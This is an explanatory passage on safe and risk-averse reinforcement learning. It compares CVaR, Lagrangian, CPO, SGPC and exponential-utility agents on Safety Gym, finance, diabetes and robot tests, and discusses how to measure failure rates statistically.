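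Chow and colleagues simulated a vehicle crossing a grid of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles, where a collision ended the run. The vehicle moved in a random direction 5% of the time. Each move carried a penalty of 1 point, and a collision carried a penalty of 40. The researchers computed policies on the original map, then tested each policy 20 times on each of 20 altered maps, in which every obstacle had a 0.5 probability of being moved to a neighboring cell. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 of its 400 runs, while the CVaR policy with α = 0.11 failed in 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average penalty was about 4% higher.

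Their algorithm uses the shortcut that Hau and colleagues later showed can misjudge a policy's CVaR, but the failure counts come from running the policies and don't depend on those estimates. The worst-case formula doesn't fully explain the result, because an obstacle that moves into a free cell can make a collision possible where the model gave it probability zero, and the CVaR adversary doesn't account for that. The policy kept its distance from obstacles because of the random moves, and that distance also protected it from errors in the map.

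## How much performance does caution cost in tests?

Caution reduced performance only slightly in Chow and colleagues' tests, where the CVaR policy had far fewer collisions and an average penalty only about 4% higher on successful runs. In other tests, cautious agents lost most of their reward, lost almost none, or earned more than risk-neutral agents. The result depends on the task, the algorithm, and whether an unsafe act ends the run.

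### Safety Gym

In November 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves through a cluttered area. The robot is a "Point" that can turn and drive, a wheeled "Car" or a four-legged "Doggo". It has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, and it earns reward for progress. A separate signal, called the cost, is 1 on every step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area or touching a fragile object.

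Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested algorithms on 18 of these tasks. They set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run, or 2.5%, on average. They trained each algorithm three times on each task, using a different random seed (the number that determines the random events in a training run) each time.

The table compares three constrained methods with an agent trained with PPO to ignore the costs. Each cell gives the reward, then the average cost above the limit, both as shares of the PPO agent's values.

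| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 35% / 5% | 57% / 1% | 101% / 35% |
| Car | 37% / 0.4% | 37% / 2% | 79% / 36% |
| Doggo | 0% / 2% | 5% / 2% | 55% / 107% |
| All | 24% / 3% | 33% / 2% | 78% / 59% |

The two Lagrangian methods add an adjustable penalty on cost to PPO and to TRPO, a related algorithm. They nearly met the cost limit but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues had introduced two years earlier, earned much more reward but removed less than half of the excess cost. Earlier tests had favored CPO, so OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), calls the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO". Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's poor result to approximation errors in its updates. Their tests also left out a failure predictor that the original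 CPO experiments had used.

Caution reduced reward more when the area held more unsafe objects. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 51% of PPO's reward on the nine easier tasks and 15% on the nine more crowded ones.

PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward on the Doggo robot. PPO could learn to walk when it ignored the costs. The constrained methods could avoid hazards with the simpler robots, but they struggled to learn walking and safety together. A robot that stands still also earns no reward and incurs little cost, so PPO-Lagrangian's low cost is not evidence of skill.

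### Results from 2026

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updated these tasks and added new robots, as well as running tasks in which a robot gets more reward for moving faster but must stay under a speed limit.

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) used eight of the tasks to test a remedy for Lagrangian methods, which tend to drift back and forth across the cost limit. The algorithm finds training actions whose predicted cost is too high, tries small random changes to them, and pulls the policy toward a nearby action with a lower predicted cost. Unlike the Lagrange multiplier, this pull doesn't weaken when the policy becomes safe.

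Each method was trained with five seeds, and each trained agent then ran 100 times, for 500 test runs per method and task. The table gives some of the results at a cost limit of 25. SAC and TD3 are standard algorithms that reuse stored experience, and CVPO is another constrained method.

| Method | Tasks over the limit, of 8 | Two-legged walker: reward / cost | Point robot reaching goals: reward / cost |
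|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 4 | 921 / 27.1 | 20.6 / 21.3 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 3 | 2,680 / 14.1 | 23.5 / 24.1 |
| CVPO | 1 | 2,144 / 14.8 | 26.8 / 24.9 |
| CPO | 6 | 1,520 / 44.9 | 7.1 / 19.4 |
| SAC with SGPC | 0 | 2,831 / 1.5 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| TD3 with SGPC | 0 | 2,851 / 11.7 | 23.3 / 9.6 |

On the walker, the agents trained with SGPC earned the most reward and had the lowest costs, so the other constrained agents lost some of their reward because they learned poorly, not because of the cost limit. CPO did worst, but it can't reuse old experience and had at most 3 million training steps, compared with at least 10 million in the 2019 tests. Liu and colleagues note that it was still improving on several tasks.

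They didn't include an agent without a limit, so these results don't show how much the limit reduced the reward. Their tests with stricter limits give an indirect estimate. The next table shows how the average reward changed when they lowered the limit from 25 to 5.

| Task | SAC with SGPC | TD3 with SGPC |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged ant | −2% | +14% |
| One-legged hopper | −7% | +28% |
| Two-legged walker | −8% | −5% |
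| Point robot reaching goals | −27% | −5% |

A stricter limit can't raise the highest achievable reward, so the increases must reflect how well the agents happened to learn. Much of the 27% loss probably has the same cause. The average reward fell from 25.6 to 18.7, and the standard deviation rose from 1.4 to 9.7. These figures are consistent with four of the five trained agents earning about 23 points each and the fifth earning almost nothing.

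An older method, SAC-PID, averaged only 11.4 points on this task at the limit of 5, with a standard deviation of 13.7. We would see roughly these figures if three of its five agents had scored almost nothing. Its average cost of 2.9 was the lowest among the five older methods that Liu and colleagues tested at this limit. Strict limits may reduce the average reward because some agents never learn the task, even if the other agents' rewards fall only slightly.

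An average can also hide an agent that far exceeds the cost limit. On another running task, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 195 and a standard deviation of 389. These figures are consistent with four agents having almost no cost and a fifth having a cost of about 976 per run. The rewards fit the same pattern, with the fifth agent earning about 10,000 points and the others about 1,600 each. A designer who trained only one agent this way might get one like the fifth.

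### Unsafe steps and permanent failure

None of these results measures the probability of ruin, because a run continues after the robot enters a hazardous area or breaks the speed limit. The robot can repeat these violations hundreds of times in the same run.

An average cost of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run doesn't determine how many runs include an unsafe step. Every run could have 25, or 2.5% of runs could be unsafe throughout while the rest are safe. If the first unsafe step were fatal, the share of runs ending in failure could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. If each step also had an independent 2.5% chance of being unsafe, the robot would last 40 steps on average.

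Some runs can exceed the cost limit even when the average cost is below it. For the Point robot with SAC and SGPC, the average cost was 12.6 and the standard deviation was 16.7. If every run had stayed within the limit of 25, the standard deviation could not have exceeded 12.5, so some runs must have gone over.

The agents also took many unsafe steps while learning. At the 2.5% limit, a training run of 10 million steps contains 250,000 unsafe ones. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the average rate of unsafe steps over the whole of training. PPO-Lagrangian's rate was about a quarter of PPO's.

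Vignola and colleagues kept an agent within its cost limit throughout learning in two simulated tasks, with five seeds each. The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward, so caution barely reduced performance in those tasks. But the researchers acknowledge that the resets their method needs are difficult to carry out on a real system.

A designer can turn such a task into a test of irreversible failure by ending the run permanently at the first violation. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this kind of absorbing failure state as a way to represent limits that must hold at every step.

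Making failure permanent in a test can turn the measured loss from caution into a gain. If a test replaces the delivery robot after every trip, the safe route earns about 10% less reward than the direct one. If the test instead lasts 1,000 trips and doesn't replace a destroyed robot, the safe route earns about nine times as much.

### Exponential utility compared with CVaR

Jonnalagadda and colleagues compared their exponential-utility agent with CVaR and distributional methods, which learn the whole distribution of returns. They used five seeds.

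In CliffWalking, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. With β = 0.01, the exponential agent kept away from the edge and took 17.0 steps on average, about 10% more than its risk-neutral version, which took 15.5. An exponential form of Q-learning with the same β took 20.5 steps. Three CVaR methods averaged between 14.2 and 16.7 steps and did not keep a consistent distance from the edge.

The comparison gives the length of each path but not the number of falls, so it shows how much longer the detour is but not how much safer. Moves in CliffWalking have no random outcomes, so an agent that reliably follows the edge never falls. Staying away from the edge protects the agent only from its own random or mistaken actions.

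The researchers also trained agents to invest in large American companies, using data from 2013 to 2019. They used data from 2020 to choose each method's settings and data from 2021 to 2023 to test the agents. The agents could bet on prices falling and take positions larger than their capital. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average return divided by its volatility. The researchers calculated the largest fall by adding up returns without compounding, so it can exceed 100%.

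| Agent | Total return | Largest fall | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 0.10 | +46% | 24.9% | −0.86 |
| Exponential, β = 0.05 | +24% | 13.4% | −0.40 |
| Exponential, β = 0.01 | +22% | 23.1% | 0.06 |
| Same method, risk-neutral | −90% | 129.8% | −0.68 |
| Distributional, with CVaR | +47% | 19.1% | 0.66 |

Within the exponential method, caution did not reduce performance, because the risk-neutral version took highly leveraged positions and lost most of its money. But the CVaR agent did better on all three measures than the exponential agent with β = 0.01, which had the best Sharpe ratio in 2020. Jonnalagadda and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their simpler method performed broadly comparably and let the designer adjust caution with a single number.

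A single portfolio can't have both the reported total return of +46% and the reported Sharpe ratio of −0.86, because a portfolio that grows over the period must have a positive average return. The figures may combine training runs that ended very differently. The table is therefore better evidence for the broad contrast between risk-averse and risk-neutral agents than for any ranking of the β values.

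### Tests with permanent failure

Few of the tests include a failure that the agent can't recover from. In Su and colleagues' gambler experiment, removing a 12% risk of going broke reduced average final capital by about a tenth. In Chow and colleagues' experiment, a vehicle that hit an obstacle also stopped permanently.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues tested their agent on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which too much insulin can kill the patient. The agent received only the patient's current blood glucose, with no information about meals. For one simulated adult, the risk-neutral algorithm SAC let glucose swing between high and low and eventually drove it to a fatal level. The exponential agent with β = 0.01 kept glucose stable.

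In this example, the cautious agent was both safer and better at the task. But the researchers illustrate the result with one patient profile and don't give a death rate. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so risk aversion may not explain the whole difference, although the researchers report that risk-neutral agents in general gave too much insulin.

Mestres and colleagues trained a small drone to fly to changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved toward it. They wanted at most 5% of 10-second flights to include a violation, which meant coming within 10 centimeters of an obstacle or the edge of the arena. Contact ended a simulated flight, but a drone could come that close without hitting anything, so the violation rate is not the crash rate.

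Over five seeds, the method kept the violation rate low throughout training and achieved a return comparable to PPO's. PPO's return was somewhat higher, but it had more violations despite penalties for collisions and near misses. Raising those penalties made PPO's training unstable.

They then used the same approach on a humanoid robot, with a tolerance of 10%. In simulation, the robot learned to walk with far fewer violations than with PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. In a squatting task, the approach was safer than PPO-Lagrangian with nearly the same performance, and it beat CPO on both measures. PPO with a penalty in its reward did about as well, but only with the right penalty weight, which varied greatly between tasks. A violation in squatting means that the robot's base drops below 40 centimeters, so here too a violation is not the same as a fall.

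The policies then worked on the real robots without further training. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena. Mestres and colleagues demonstrate that the transfer is possible, but they give no number of trials or failure rate for the real robots, so their results don't establish how reliable it is. The drone trained for about 790 million steps, or three months of flight time, in a simulator where crashes did no damage.

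### Reading the results

The same policy can look very different when judged by its average return, its return in the worst runs or its failure rate. Suppose the delivery robot's direct route has a hazard of 0.01%. For a single trip, its average return is 89.99 points and its average over the worst 5% of trips is 89.82, compared with 80 on the safe route. The direct route scores higher on both measures, and only the failure rate shows that it destroys one robot in 10,000 trips. A test should therefore report the failure rate separately, along with the length of a run.

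A method with a badly chosen α, β or cost limit can appear to give up too much reward or to be too dangerous, even if another setting would have worked well. A fairer test runs each method at several settings and compares their rewards at similar failure rates. The designer should choose the final setting on separate data, as Jonnalagadda and colleagues did for their investment agents.

They also suggest a starting value for β. The designer runs a risk-neutral policy, estimates the mean μ and variance σ² of its return, and sets

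β = ρ · |μ|/σ²

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and expresses how cautious the agent should be. This makes the choice independent of the units of reward. But if the runs include no failures, the estimated variance may be far too low. If every recorded trip on the direct route earned 90 points, it is zero and the formula gives no value at all.

A small number of successful tests is weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that the delivery robot needs hundreds of trips to expose a 1% hazard. If n independent runs include no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

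1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

To confirm the drone's 5% tolerance on real hardware, Mestres and colleagues would need at least 59 flights in a row without a violation. Comparing two methods takes more runs. If one method fails in 1% of runs and the other in 0.5%, a test needs about 4,700 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

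These figures apply to one trained policy. The 500 test runs in Liu and colleagues' experiments came from only five training runs per method, so they are much weaker evidence about the next policy the method trains. Even if all five agents are safe, the method could still produce an unsafe one in up to 45% of training runs. With only three training runs, as in the 2019 tests, that figure rises to 63%.
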